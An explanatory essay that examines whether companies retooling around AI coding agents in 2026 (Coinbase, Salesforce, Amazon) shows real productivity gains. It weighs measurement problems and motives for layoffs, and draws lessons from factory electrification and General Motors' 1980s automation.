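# Do companies that reorganise around AI agents show that AI raises productivity?

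## What companies are doing, and what would count as a productivity gain

Retooling means changing a company's teams, roles, processes and headcount to fit a new technology, beyond buying the tool. In 2026 many companies, most of them in the technology industry, retooled around AI agents, especially coding agents, which plan, write, test and revise code over many steps with little supervision. The changes are similar across companies. Managers split software teams into smaller "AI-native" ones, in which a few people, or sometimes just one, direct agents that do much of the work. They also remove layers of management, set targets for how much their staff use AI, and often give AI as the reason when they cut jobs or stop hiring. Axios' *AI becomes the easy alibi for waves of layoffs* (2026) reports that AI was the top reason employers gave for US layoffs in the first quarter of the year, in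 a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

*Coinbase didn't just lay off 14% of its staff due to AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, cut just under 700 jobs in May, capped the hierarchy at five layers below himself and replaced "pure managers" with "player-coaches" who also do their team's work. The business-software company Salesforce gave coding agents to 15,000 engineers and says it set every engineering team a target of "exponential productivity" within 90 days. Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, saying that AI lets companies innovate faster and so calls for leaner organisation, and about 16,000 more in January (Amazon, 2026).

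Executives at all three companies describe faster work. Whether faster work amounts to higher productivity depends on what one counts.

### Output per hour, and what companies count instead

Economists rely on two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for increases in labour and capital (machines, buildings and software the company owns).

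A hypothetical software company has 100 staff, who together work 200,000 hours a year and produce $40 million of output, or $200 an hour. The next year the company buys a lot of computing equipment, and the same people working the same hours produce $43.2 million after inflation. Labour productivity has risen by 8%, to $216 an hour. Some of that rise comes from the equipment, which TFP excludes. If the company's capital stock grew by 15% and capital earns 40% of its income, the extra capital accounts for 0.4 × 15%, or 6 percentage points of the growth. Hours did not change, so labour accounts for none, and TFP rose by the remaining 2%.

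Both measures start from output, meaning what customers get, valued at constant prices and net of what the company bought from its suppliers. Lines of code are a poor measure of output, since a longer program need not do more. Pull requests, the bundles of code changes that engineers submit for review before they are merged into the main program, are also a poor measure. Customers use the finished releases, and a company can merge many more pull requests without releasing anything better or sooner.

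Salesforce's figures are among the most detailed that any large company has published, and they illustrate the difficulty of measuring productivity. Salesforce reported that in April 2026 each developer completed 50.8% more work items than a year earlier and merged 79% more pull requests, while the company's "Effective Output" score, which a machine-learning model assigns to code, rose 151.3%. Output was therefore about 1.5, 1.8 or 2.5 times as high, depending on the measure. Salesforce also reported that customer-facing incidents per merged pull request fell by 47.1%, but because developers merged 79% more pull requests, this works out to only about 5% fewer incidents per developer. These figures could mean that engineers shipped nearly twice as much without causing more incidents, which would be a big gain, or that they split much the same work into smaller pull requests, which would be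 no gain.

In Salesforce's best single example, one team moved 33 interfaces between programs to a new system in 13 days. The company estimated that the old method would have taken 231 person-days and called the new one 18 times faster, but this compares labour with calendar days. If five people worked on the job throughout, they spent 65 person-days, and the old method would have needed about 3.6 times as much labour. That is still impressive, but it is a task-level gain, a speed-up on one step or one kind of work. The share of it that reaches finished output (its pass-through) depends on every other step. Salesforce found that the teams that missed the 90-day target had run into approval chains and dependencies on other teams. These are bottlenecks, steps that have not sped up and so limit the whole process. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reported that Dropbox also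 regards pull-request volume alone as an incomplete picture of engineering output.

Executives like revenue per employee and profit margin because both are closely tied to money. Heather Zorn, an Amazon vice president quoted in Rogelberg's *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (2026), called revenue growth "the ultimate KPI", or key performance indicator. Yet the invented company can raise both figures without producing anything extra. If it raises its prices by 10% and keeps its customers, both go up. If it dismisses 20 of its 100 staff and hires them back through a contractor, revenue per employee rises by 25%. Revenue per employee also leaves out the cost of the AI. McKinsey's *Beyond the copilot*, a survey of 334 product and engineering leaders from the second quarter of 2026, put spending on AI and the systems around it at up to 20% of existing labour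 costs. These measures can also miss a productivity gain, because a company that passes its savings on to customers as lower prices may show flat revenue and a flat margin.

### The argument from behaviour

Outsiders rarely get a clean measure of a company's output, so many people judge AI's effect on productivity by what companies do. They reason that since firms are paying to reorganise around AI, the gains must be real.

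There is a serious argument that companies' decisions to reorganise around AI are evidence that it raises productivity. Managers can see how long releases take, how many defects customers report and what each team costs, while outsiders cannot. Before committing itself, Salesforce ran a 30-day pilot with about 44 teams and more than 200 engineers, deliberately including teams that maintain old, tangled systems and engineers who doubted the tools. A company that reorganises also pays severance, loses people who understand its systems and takes on a new bill for AI, and executives who own shares lose money themselves if the change fails. Executives risk more by dismissing 700 people because of AI, and perhaps having to hire them back, than by telling a pollster that it helps. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, told Axios that claims of AI-related layoffs are most credible at large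 technology companies, where staff already use the tools heavily. Axios added that these companies had already shed the excess staff from their pandemic hiring boom, which removes one of the usual rival explanations for the layoffs.

The companies' internal usage data is weak evidence of productivity gains. Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and ranked staff by their consumption of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The Decoder, relaying the *Financial Times*, reported that some employees responded by running an AI tool just to raise their numbers. Amazon told staff that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but some did not believe it. According to Gergely, in *The Pulse*, developers at companies including Microsoft and Salesforce were running up token use for the same reason. Fortune (2026) connected the practice to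 Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Armstrong went further at Coinbase, giving engineers until the end of a week to start using AI coding tools and firing some of those who missed the deadline. Usage at a company run that way will be high whether or not the tools are useful.

Some companies use better measures. McKinsey defined "top accelerators" as organisations where, by the respondent's own estimate, more than a quarter of teams had at least doubled their productivity. Of these, 86% tracked outcomes such as quality and speed. The organisations with the smallest gains relied disproportionately on tool adoption, which does not show whether productivity has risen.

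### Reasons to reorganise without a gain

A company may reorganise around AI for gains it expects but does not yet have. Armstrong wrote, in a post that Banking Dive quoted, that "the biggest risk now is not taking action" and that Coinbase was "adjusting early". In a June 2025 memo, quoted in TheWrap's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs to Meet ‘This Generation of AI’*, Amazon's chief executive Andy Jassy expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce "in the next few years". These expectations may prove right, and poor productivity figures today would not refute them. Official measures understate growth at first because they miss what companies invest in reorganising, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. But an early reorganisation is evidence of what executives forecast, and they may base that forecast on the same demonstrations and press coverage that everyone else has seen.

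Companies could also reorganise by imitating each other, without any gain in productivity. It is safer for an executive to fail alongside the rest of the industry than to be the only one who held out and fell behind. Advisers supply a template to copy. One of McKinsey's "progress markers" for the change is that at least 70% of job descriptions have changed and teams have shrunk to two to four people working alongside agents. A company could meet that marker without releasing anything sooner. The reorganisations of 2026 have similar pods and flattened hierarchies, which fits copying, but it fits equally well with the same technology leading many companies separately to the same sensible answer.

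Companies also address these announcements to investors. Aleksandar Tomic, an associate dean at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that some chief executives present layoffs as a search for efficiency because the market would punish an admission of business trouble, "and then their stock price goes up". Coinbase's shares rose by 4.1% on the day it announced its restructuring, according to Mahoning Matters' *Coinbase CEO announces major restructuring before earnings* (2026), and shares in the payments company Block jumped after it cut 40% of its staff. One day's rise in a crypto exchange's shares is weak evidence, and such gains do not seem to last for every company. Of the four companies that Axios compared in early May (Coinbase, Block, Pinterest and Shopify), only Block was ahead of the S&P 500 share index for the year. None of the four appeared to have given concrete figures on AI productivity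 in earnings calls before announcing its cuts, although a company with good figures would have had a strong reason to show them to investors.

Some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, calls "AI-washing". Coinbase announced its layoffs during a slump in the crypto market, which Armstrong named as one of his reasons. Unchained reported that Dan Dolev, an analyst at Mizuho Securities, thought the slump was "probably the real reason for most of the cuts" and AI "an easy excuse". Coinbase's earlier layoffs support his view, since it cut 18% of its staff in 2022 and another 21% in January 2023, before it had any coding agents. At Amazon, spending on AI may itself have led to the layoffs. Washington Examiner's *Amazon employees face layoffs as company frees up cash for AI spending* described Jassy as cutting costs to invest more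 in AI and data centres. If that is right, Amazon cut jobs because AI is expensive, and the layoffs are not evidence of how much AI produces.

It is hard to tell from outside which of these motives applies, because companies give inconsistent explanations. Amazon's October 2025 announcement presented AI as a reason to be leaner. Days later, Jassy told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least", and attributed them to culture, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). The January announcement of 16,000 further cuts did not mention AI. Salesforce also left AI out of its filings with state officials, while its chief executive, Marc Benioff, continued to credit AI for efficiency, according to Stan's *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* (2026). In May, Benioff had told investors that the number of engineers had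 stayed at around 15,000 for about two years because AI made them more efficient, according to Burleigh's *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* (2026). That may be true, but Salesforce may also have had little need for more engineers, since its revenue had grown by less than 10% a year for six straight quarters.

### How far retooling should move belief

The gains may be real despite these motives. The motives matter because retooling is evidence of gains only to the extent that a company is more likely to retool when its gains are real than when they are not.

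Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI has raised productivity at 100 of 200 companies, so any one company has a 50% chance of a real gain. If 80% of the companies with gains retool, and 60% of those without gains also do so for reasons like those above, then 140 companies retool and 80 of them have gains. Learning that a company has retooled should therefore raise an observer's confidence that it has a gain only from 50% to 57%. If instead only 20% of the companies without gains retool, then 100 companies retool, 80 of them with gains, and confidence should rise to 80%. Retooling is stronger evidence in the second case only because fewer companies without gains do it.

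The same calculation is easier to extend to many companies when it is done in odds. The chance that a company retools if agents bring gains, divided by the chance that it retools if they don't, is 80/60, or about 1.33, in the weak case and 80/20, or 4, in the strong one. Multiplying the prior odds, here 1 to 1, by that ratio gives the updated odds. If the question is whether agents raise productivity at software companies in general, and ten companies independently decide to retool, the ratio applies once for each company. Even the weak ratio then raises the odds to about 18 to 1, or 95% confidence, which is why a long list of retooling companies feels so persuasive. If nine of the ten copied the first, however, the list is little more informative than a single company, and confidence falls back towards 57%. Imitation weakens the evidence in two ways, because it makes companies likelier to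 retool when there are no gains and makes their decisions depend on one another.

Real values for these percentages are scarce. McKinsey's survey comes closest, since it sorted organisations by how far they had changed. Of those that built AI into their workflows and also redesigned people's roles, 40% became top accelerators, compared with 27% of those that left roles alone and 17% of those that had only adopted some tools. So redesigning work and large gains do go together, according to the leaders surveyed. The other 60% of organisations that redesigned both workflows and roles did not reach that high threshold, though some surely had smaller gains. Yet 30% of the respondents at director level or above said that their teams' productivity had fallen. It is also uncertain whether the redesigns caused the gains, because companies where agents already work well have more reason to redesign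 jobs around them. McKinsey also has an interest in the finding, since it advises companies on such redesigns.

Briggs suggested to Axios that concrete productivity metrics would help separate real AI-driven job losses from executives' storytelling. They would help because a company without gains can announce pods as easily as a company with them, but it would struggle to show shorter release times or more output per hour. Few companies publish such figures, so the remaining way to judge how often firms retool without gains is to look at technologies whose results are already known.

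## Electric motors in factories, 1890s to 1920s

American factory owners began installing electric motors in the 1880s. By the end of the 1920s, motors had largely replaced steam engines, and manufacturing productivity was growing several times faster than before. Productivity growth barely changed for most of the years in between, even as motors spread. Economists have argued for decades about why.

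### The steam factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from the trade journals and engineering debates of the time. In a typical factory of the early 1880s, one steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts carried the motion between floors through holes in the ceilings. Other belts carried it from the line shafts to shorter countershafts, and from there down to the machines.

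Machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work, so materials often doubled back across the factory. Having several floors kept the machines close to the engine, but the building needed heavy walls and roofs to carry the shafting. The whole network turned from morning until night, even when few machines were in use, and turning it took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft or the engine broke, work stopped in a whole room or the entire factory.

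### Three ways to install a motor

The earliest buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor and left everything else alone. At the Ponemah textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, engineers put the motors in the basement near the old engines, and one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The change let the mill draw power from a distant dam. Small workshops saved money by switching because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Large factories with good engines had little reason to switch because steam was still cheaper for them.

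In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a much shorter shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting spread over perhaps 40 shops. Managers could now shut down one department, or run it alone at night. They could also put related machines together and build a shop facing any direction. The Keating Wheel Company's 1897 factory had six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts and long shafts. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving came to less than 1% of total costs.

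The last stage, "unit drive", gave each machine its own motor. Most engineers of the 1890s advised against it for all but the largest machines, because it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive. Each motor had to handle its own machine's peak load, while a group motor had to handle only the average load of its machines. But with unit drive, a motor failure stopped only one machine, and the factory no longer needed shafts. Managers could place machines in the order of the work, on a single storey under a lighter roof, with cranes running overhead where the belts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same building.

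Manufacturers reported large gains from switching to electric motors. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their accounts as a rise in output of 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts. These claims resemble those that executives now make about coding agents. The claims about motors came from enthusiasts at engineering meetings, some of whom sold electrical equipment, and nobody checked them against factories that had kept their shafts.

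### Productivity before and after 1919

National figures showed no such jump for another two decades. Devine's data give, at ten-year intervals, the electric share of the power driving factory machinery, output per hour and output per unit of capital.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Change in output per hour over the previous ten years | Change in output per unit of capital over the previous ten years |
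|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | just under 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | over 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | about 78% | +72% | +52% |

The reports of 1901 could still have been accurate. When motors supplied about 5% of factory power, a 30% gain in every factory that used them would have raised total output by only about 1.5%. That explanation was less convincing by 1919, when motors supplied over half the power and output per hour had just grown more slowly than in the other two decades. In the 1920s, manufacturers produced 64% more with about 5% fewer hours of work.

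*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Paul David, a Stanford economist, made the delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. According to the World Economic Forum's *The latest technology isn't enough* (2019), he found that managers at first put electric motors into factories designed for steam engines, laying "one technical system upon a preexisting stratum".

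### Why the gains took decades

A motor on every machine might be better than shafts and belts, but few factory owners would scrap working shafts and belts they had already paid for. David and Wright regard this as the main reason that electrification was slow before the 1920s. Devine found a shoe factory in Maine that ran its line shafts from electric motors until 1962. The change had to wait for companies to build new plants, which they did in large numbers during the investment boom of the 1920s.

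The skills and equipment for electrifying factories were also scarce. In 1901 toolmakers generally did not build their machines for direct connection to a motor, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as only a trend. Many manufacturers lacked the expertise to plan an electrified factory. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company, an electric utility, began lending motors to customers and doing the engineering and installation for free. Even experts disagreed about the best design, and a General Electric engineer was still recommending group drive for many uses in 1926.

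Finally, electricity was expensive or unavailable in many places. In 1909 factories generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity, which small firms often could not afford to do. Electricity prices fell substantially only after about 1914 to 1917, when utilities built large central power stations and linked them into regional networks. By 1919 utilities supplied 57% of factories' motor capacity.

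Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) argue in *Powering Up Productivity* that this last reason explains most of the delay. They compared industries that had needed a lot of power in 1890, before electrification, with industries that had needed little, and tested whether the productivity gap between them grew faster in counties within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant. Faster growth there would make cheap electricity the likely cause, because the comparison removes anything that affected a whole industry or a whole county. By 1900 labour productivity in the power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants had risen about 4% more than the comparison would predict, and by 1920 about 11% more. When the researchers compared industries without regard to location, the gains appeared in 1930, as in the usual story. On this account, the national lag was long because most factories lacked cheap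 power, and those that had it gained quickly.

This seriously challenges the view that manufacturers needed decades to learn how to reorganise, but it does not show that they gained without reorganising. Within about ten years the same industries had more capital per worker, a smaller share of craftsmen and a wider range of occupations, so they seem to have changed how they worked as soon as electricity was cheap enough to make the change worthwhile. The early estimates are also indirect, because the researchers had figures on electricity use by county and industry only for 1920 and inferred it from location for other years. David and Wright had already named the price of power as one cause of the delay, so the dispute is largely over how much of the delay the price explains.

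### What else changed in the 1920s

Electrification may explain only part of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Mass immigration from Europe, which had averaged more than a million people a year before 1914, stopped during the war, and Congress then restricted it. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to economise on labour. Ford's assembly line also spread quickly through other industries.

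David and Wright accept all of this and argue that electrification and the new labour market reinforced each other. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main manufacturing groups, so the cause must have been something that most industries shared, which is consistent with a large role for motors. The industries that electrified more also tended to get more output from their capital. But high wages affected most industries too. British manufacturing was about as electrified as American by the end of the 1930s, and its wages had also jumped after the war. Its TFP growth rose from 0.6% a year before 1914 to 1.9% between 1924 and 1937, a clear improvement but far short of the American surge. David and Wright suspect that American managers had more practice at using expensive labour well, and that American high schools supplied workers who could pick up new routines.

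The World Economic Forum article credits electrification with half of the productivity growth in 1920s manufacturing, while Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, reports earlier estimates of between a quarter and a half. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, reject the idea that electricity also drove growth through spillovers into other industries. They instead credit the ease with which better American firms displaced worse ones. They also found that earlier estimates, including those David and Wright used, had understated how much education was improving the workforce and so had overstated TFP growth across the economy.

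Even a quarter looks high on Damron's own data if electrification means only the switch from steam to electricity. He used reports that North Carolina's factories, including 714 cotton mills, filed with the state between 1905 and 1926, and compared each mill before and after it adopted electricity. Labour productivity rose by about 10% relative to mills that had not switched, and TFP by about 9%. In other industries, a smaller set of factories he could track over time gained about 25% in output per worker. During the 1920s, the electric share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points and output per hour rose by 72%. If each switch raised output per worker by 10% to 25%, that decade's switches added only about 2.5% to 6% across manufacturing.

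This is a rough calculation, since it treats a share of horsepower as a share of production. Still, if electrification caused a quarter or more of the surge, much of the gain must have come from factories that already had motors and switched from group drive to unit drive, or from companies that built new plants around unit drive. No one collected comprehensive figures on which factories used which system, so historians cannot measure this shift directly.

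### Swapped engines and rebuilt factories

Damron comes closest to measuring it. Mills that ran on electricity alone produced about 11% more per worker than mills with no electricity. Mills that added electricity to their steam or water power produced about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Reorganisation, meaning a better arrangement of the machines, is the most likely reason for the gap, although Damron reached that conclusion largely by elimination. Mills that electrified installed about 7% more spindles per worker, but the extra machinery explains little, because TFP rose almost as much as labour productivity. Electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts and did not make noticeably more valuable cloth. However, Damron could not see the floor plans. Fully electric mills were often newer, since nearly all new mills opened with electricity after 1915,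 and new mills have advantages besides their wiring. Better management could also explain some of the gap, but Damron found that mills that were already more productive did not electrify any sooner than the rest, which counts against this.

The North Carolina mills support a narrow version of David's argument. Factories that replaced the power source but left the process alone gained little, and the large gains went to those whose owners also changed how work moved through the building. About three in ten electrified mills still used steam or water as well. Anyone who took a motor as proof of higher productivity would have counted those mills as successes, and would have learned far more by asking how the owner had used the motor.

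A company that gives every engineer a coding agent but keeps its old approval chains is much like the Ponemah mill, which used a new engine to turn its old shafts. Salesforce's slower teams had this problem. Most of the reorganisations of 2026 also change teams and management. But factory owners who adopted unit drive removed a specific obstacle, the shaft, which had forced work to travel in the wrong order. Cutting a layer of managers removes an obstacle only if that layer was holding up the work, and a company can cut it without finding out whether it was.

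The history of electrification also does not show how often companies retool and gain nothing, which is the figure that matters most in judging the reorganisations of 2026. Historians know a good deal about the rebuilt factories that succeeded, but very little about any whose owners replaced the shafts with a motor for every machine and ended up no better off.

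## General Motors' robots in the 1980s

In the 1980s General Motors (GM), then the world's largest carmaker, spent tens of billions of dollars on new factories, robots and computers to catch up with Toyota. But its plants were less productive in 1991 than in 1984.

### What GM bought

Roger Smith ran GM from January 1981 until July 1990, according to Deseret News' *Ex-GM boss Roger Smith dies* (2007). Japanese carmakers were then winning American customers with small, cheap, reliable cars. In a 1997 course project based on press reports, University of Texas students put Japan's cost advantage on a small car at $1,500 in 1979.

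Many American executives blamed wages for the gap, and Smith thought robots could close it. He warned the car workers' union that every extra dollar it asked for in wages made a thousand more robots "start looking more practical". *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, a Tuck School of Business teaching case, puts GM's spending on new technology and automation at $6 billion in 1983, $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985.

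Estimates of GM's total spending differ. Helper and Henderson (2014), citing a 1989 history of the company, give more than $45 billion between 1980 and 1985, but that includes acquisitions, and GM bought a computer-services company and an aircraft maker in those years. In 1986 GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, gave $45 billion as the amount GM had spent "on the automotive business" since 1980. The Texas students give $42 billion for re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones between 1980 and 1987. Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016) repeats a popular figure that covers both the 1980s and the 1990s. None of these totals separates robots and computers from the ordinary cost of new buildings and new models, so they can't be used to work out how much GM spent on automation alone.

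GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985, cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 driverless carriers called automated guided vehicles, according to University of Texas' *GM's Plants*. GM also planned to build its next family cars without a conventional assembly line. Guided vehicles would carry each car between independent work stations, so a faulty car could wait for repair without holding up the others. In November 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that GM had dropped this plan because the computers and guided vehicles still had too many bugs. GM had also cut the opening output of its planned Saturn factory from 500,000 cars a year to 200,000.

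Smith also reorganised GM to break down the barriers between functions, as the companies reorganising in 2026 want to do. In 1984 the company abolished the division that engineered car bodies and the one that ran assembly plants, and created two new groups that each controlled design, manufacturing and sales. But GM's managers had relied on informal understandings with colleagues in other divisions to get around its red tape. The reorganisation disrupted those understandings, and work slowed down.

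By 1985, GM's own reports showed that four years of heavy spending had not reduced the Japanese cost advantage. In 1986 GM built 11.7 cars per employee, against 16.1 at Ford and as many as 57.7 at Toyota. These figures exaggerate the gap, because GM made over two thirds of its own parts, which takes more staff per car than buying them. Stronger evidence comes from the Christian Science Monitor, which reported in 1986 that two of GM's newest automated plants, one in Detroit and one in its suburbs, employed more people and were less productive than many older factories belonging to its American rivals. New plants usually start badly, so the report may have described them at their worst, but productivity across GM's plants kept falling until 1991.

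### The plant in Fremont

In 1984 GM and Toyota reopened one of GM's worst factories with far less new technology. GM had closed the plant, in Fremont, California, in 1982, when absenteeism often exceeded 20% and the workers had a backlog of more than 1,000 grievances. Toyota's managers ran the new joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Helper and Henderson report that 99% of the assembly workers and 75% of the skilled tradesmen had worked at the old plant, and that Toyota rehired the whole union leadership.

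*The Machine That Changed the World* (Womack, Jones and Roos, 1990) describes what Toyota changed at NUMMI. The old union contract ran to thousands of pages and defined many narrow jobs. The new one had two job categories, and everyone worked in small teams. Toyota built a shop next to the body-welding area to stamp panels in small batches as the welders needed them. The old plant had received its panels by rail from the Midwest. Toyota also brought in its own production system, in which any worker can stop the line to fix a problem. The book came out of a research programme on the car industry at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whose researchers compared NUMMI with a Toyota plant in Japan and a GM plant near Boston.

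| | GM Framingham, 1986 | Toyota Takaoka, 1986 | NUMMI, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per car, unadjusted | 40.7 | 18.0 | not published |
| Hours worked per car, adjusted | 31 | 16 | 19 |
| Assembly defects per 100 cars | 130 or 135 | 45 | 45 |
| Stock of parts | 2 weeks | 2 hours | 2 days |

The unadjusted figure is all the hours that employees worked, divided by the number of cars. To make the plants comparable, the researchers counted only a standard set of steps: welding the body panels, applying three coats of paint, installing the parts, inspection and repair. They also adjusted for the car's size and optional equipment. Framingham did only half its own welding, which lowered its unadjusted hours, but it built a bigger car than Takaoka did, and together the adjustments cut its hours by about a quarter. The defects are those that owners reported to a market-research firm. Womack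 and colleagues give Framingham's defect figure as 130 in one table and 135 in another.

The comparison overstates GM's general weakness, since Framingham was the worst American-owned plant in the wider survey. In *The International Assembly Plant Study*, MacDuffie and Pil report that American companies' plants in North America averaged 24.9 hours per car by 1989, against 16.8 for Japanese plants in Japan. They argue that even an error of 10 to 20% in the method would leave a large gap. But they say they had no good measure of how easy each car was to assemble, which matters for NUMMI because it built a car that Toyota had designed. When GM compared one of its own plants with a Ford plant, it attributed 41% of the productivity gap to the design of the cars. For example, GM's front bumper had 100 parts and Ford's had ten.

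NUMMI is still strong evidence that Toyota's work practices could transform a failing factory with much the same workforce. It is weaker evidence about robots, because Framingham was an old-fashioned plant with far fewer welding and painting robots than Takaoka. Comparing NUMMI with Hamtramck would be a better test, but the researchers promised most plants anonymity and published no figure for Hamtramck. The Christian Science Monitor did report that NUMMI, with relatively simple technology, had the highest productivity and quality of any GM plant in the country.

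### Automation across 62 plants

MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992), in *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High-Performance Manufacturing*, studied the use of robots in 62 mass-market car plants around the world. They measured the share of production steps that machines did. They also scored each plant's work practices, giving higher scores for small stocks of parts, little space for repairs, teams, job rotation and training. They called plants with above-average scores "lean" and the rest "mass production". The table gives average hours per car and defects per 100 cars.

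| | Below-average automation | Above-average automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours, 104 defects | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that a plant needs lean practices to use high levels of automation effectively. These averages only partly support that conclusion. The more automated plants used 11 fewer hours per car under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production, so automation was associated with a large labour saving under both systems. If the advantages of automation and lean production had just added up, the automated lean plants would have needed 24 hours per car, but they needed 22. Combining the two gave no such extra benefit for defects.

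MacDuffie and Krafcik's better evidence comes from the best plants. Machines did about 16% of the work in plants below average on both productivity and quality, and about 30% in productive plants, whether or not their quality was good. In the six best plants, all Japanese-owned, the share was only a little higher, at 36%, but they scored 82 out of 100 for work practices, against 54 for the next group. MacDuffie and Krafcik interpret this to mean that moderate automation helped every plant, while going from moderate to high automation helped only plants that had changed how people worked. Six plants is a small sample, but Womack and colleagues, using the same survey, found that the most efficient plant in the world had automated 34% of its assembly steps, while the most automated one, in Europe, had automated 48% and needed 70% more labour.

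Hours per car also leave out the cost of the machines. A plant that saves 11 hours on each car has raised its labour productivity, but its total factor productivity may not have risen if the robots cost as much as the labour they saved.

### Why the robots did not pay

Many of the machines were unreliable. The University of Texas' *Results*, citing the press of the time, describes Hamtramck robots that damaged each other, smashed cars, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint everywhere, while the guided vehicles often broke down. Such faults do more harm on an assembly line than in separate workshops because a fault at one station can stop the whole line. If a line has 20 automated stations that each work 98% of the time, and any fault stops the line, it runs only about 67% of the time (0.98^20), assuming the faults are independent. According to the Tuck School of Business case, some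 of GM's plants were running at 50% of capacity because of faults in their computer systems. Roger Smith conceded that "the software has been a problem".

GM also automated work that a better-run plant would not have needed. Researchers who visited GM's Framingham plant saw workers struggling to attach parts that fitted badly, and a huge area at the end of the line full of finished cars waiting for repairs. A person can reject a bad part or ease it into place, but the robots of the 1980s mostly could not. Toyota's workers traced each defect to its cause so that it did not recur in later cars. Charles McElyea, a factory automation engineer, said that a company can only "automate confusion" if it buys the technology without preparing its workforce.

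The savings were small even when the machines worked. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at several carmakers, thought GM's accounting system misled its executives by treating any cut in labour as a cut in costs. GM had replaced assembly workers with expensive technicians and a great deal of capital. Womack and colleagues likewise concluded that badly organised high-tech plants added about as many technical and service workers as they removed from the assembly line. Helper and Henderson put direct labour at only 10% of GM's total costs. At that share, robots that eliminated a fifth of direct labour would have saved 2% of total costs, before counting what GM spent on the robots.

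Finally, GM's staff did not know the equipment well enough. American-owned plants gave new production workers an average of 46 hours of training, while Japanese-owned plants in North America gave them 370. In mass-production plants, outside suppliers or specialists usually installed new machines and fixed the early faults, and then took what they had learned to the next job. Lean plants often gave this work to the people who would run the machines. At Hamtramck, workers adjusted the robots too late because the monitoring computers produced more data than they had time to read.

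### Whether the investment paid off later

The strongest defence of GM is that it automated early. MacDuffie and Pil (1996), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, repeated the survey in 1993 and 1994. Their analysis of the 1989 data had found no relationship between automation and defects, presumably because the differences in the table above disappeared once they accounted for other features of the plants. In the second survey, more automation consistently went with better quality. They think companies had learned which machines to keep. They had seen plants around the world remove unreliable or overly complex equipment, including machines with failure rates as high as 30%. Robots and new work practices together now improved productivity and quality by more than the sum of their separate effects.

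Smith was therefore right that car factories would fill with robots. Among the 43 plants in both surveys, the number of robots per unit of output rose by 60% in about five years. Automated welding and painting clearly saved labour. But in final assembly, which employed about 60% of production workers, machines still did only 1 to 2% of the work on average. GM, Volkswagen and Fiat had all tried to automate it in the 1980s and failed. Even Toyota built a highly automated plant in the mid-1980s and then moved away from the idea.

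It is less clear that GM got its money back. The productivity J-curve predicts early losses followed by later gains, but by 1991, a decade after the spending began, the gains had not appeared. Rivals could also learn from GM's mistakes without paying for them. Ford, which couldn't afford to automate as fast in the early 1980s, had seven times the market value in 1987 that it had in 1981, while GM's share price rose by 35%. GM could probably have learned most of the same lessons from smaller, cheaper trials.

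### What GM's executives knew

GM had more information about Toyota's methods than almost any outsider, because from 1984 it could study them at first hand at NUMMI, a plant it half owned. Many of its managers did not believe what they saw there. One of Framingham's managers toured NUMMI and came away convinced that it had secret repair areas and hidden stocks of parts. Jeffrey Liker, a professor who advised GM, recalled a vice-president who ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make a GM plant look the same. The manager knew this was hopeless, because a photograph could not capture the workers' motivation or their relations with management.

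Some executives saw the problem. In 1986 Alan Smith pointed out that GM planned to spend another $34.7 billion by 1989, enough to buy Toyota and Nissan, which would almost double its worldwide market share. He asked whether GM could expect its planned spending to do the same. The board kept approving Roger Smith's plans, while trade magazines gave him awards. Insiders held as many as 41% of the board's seats by 1986, and three in five of the outside directors owned fewer than 1,000 GM shares, so they had little of their own money at risk.

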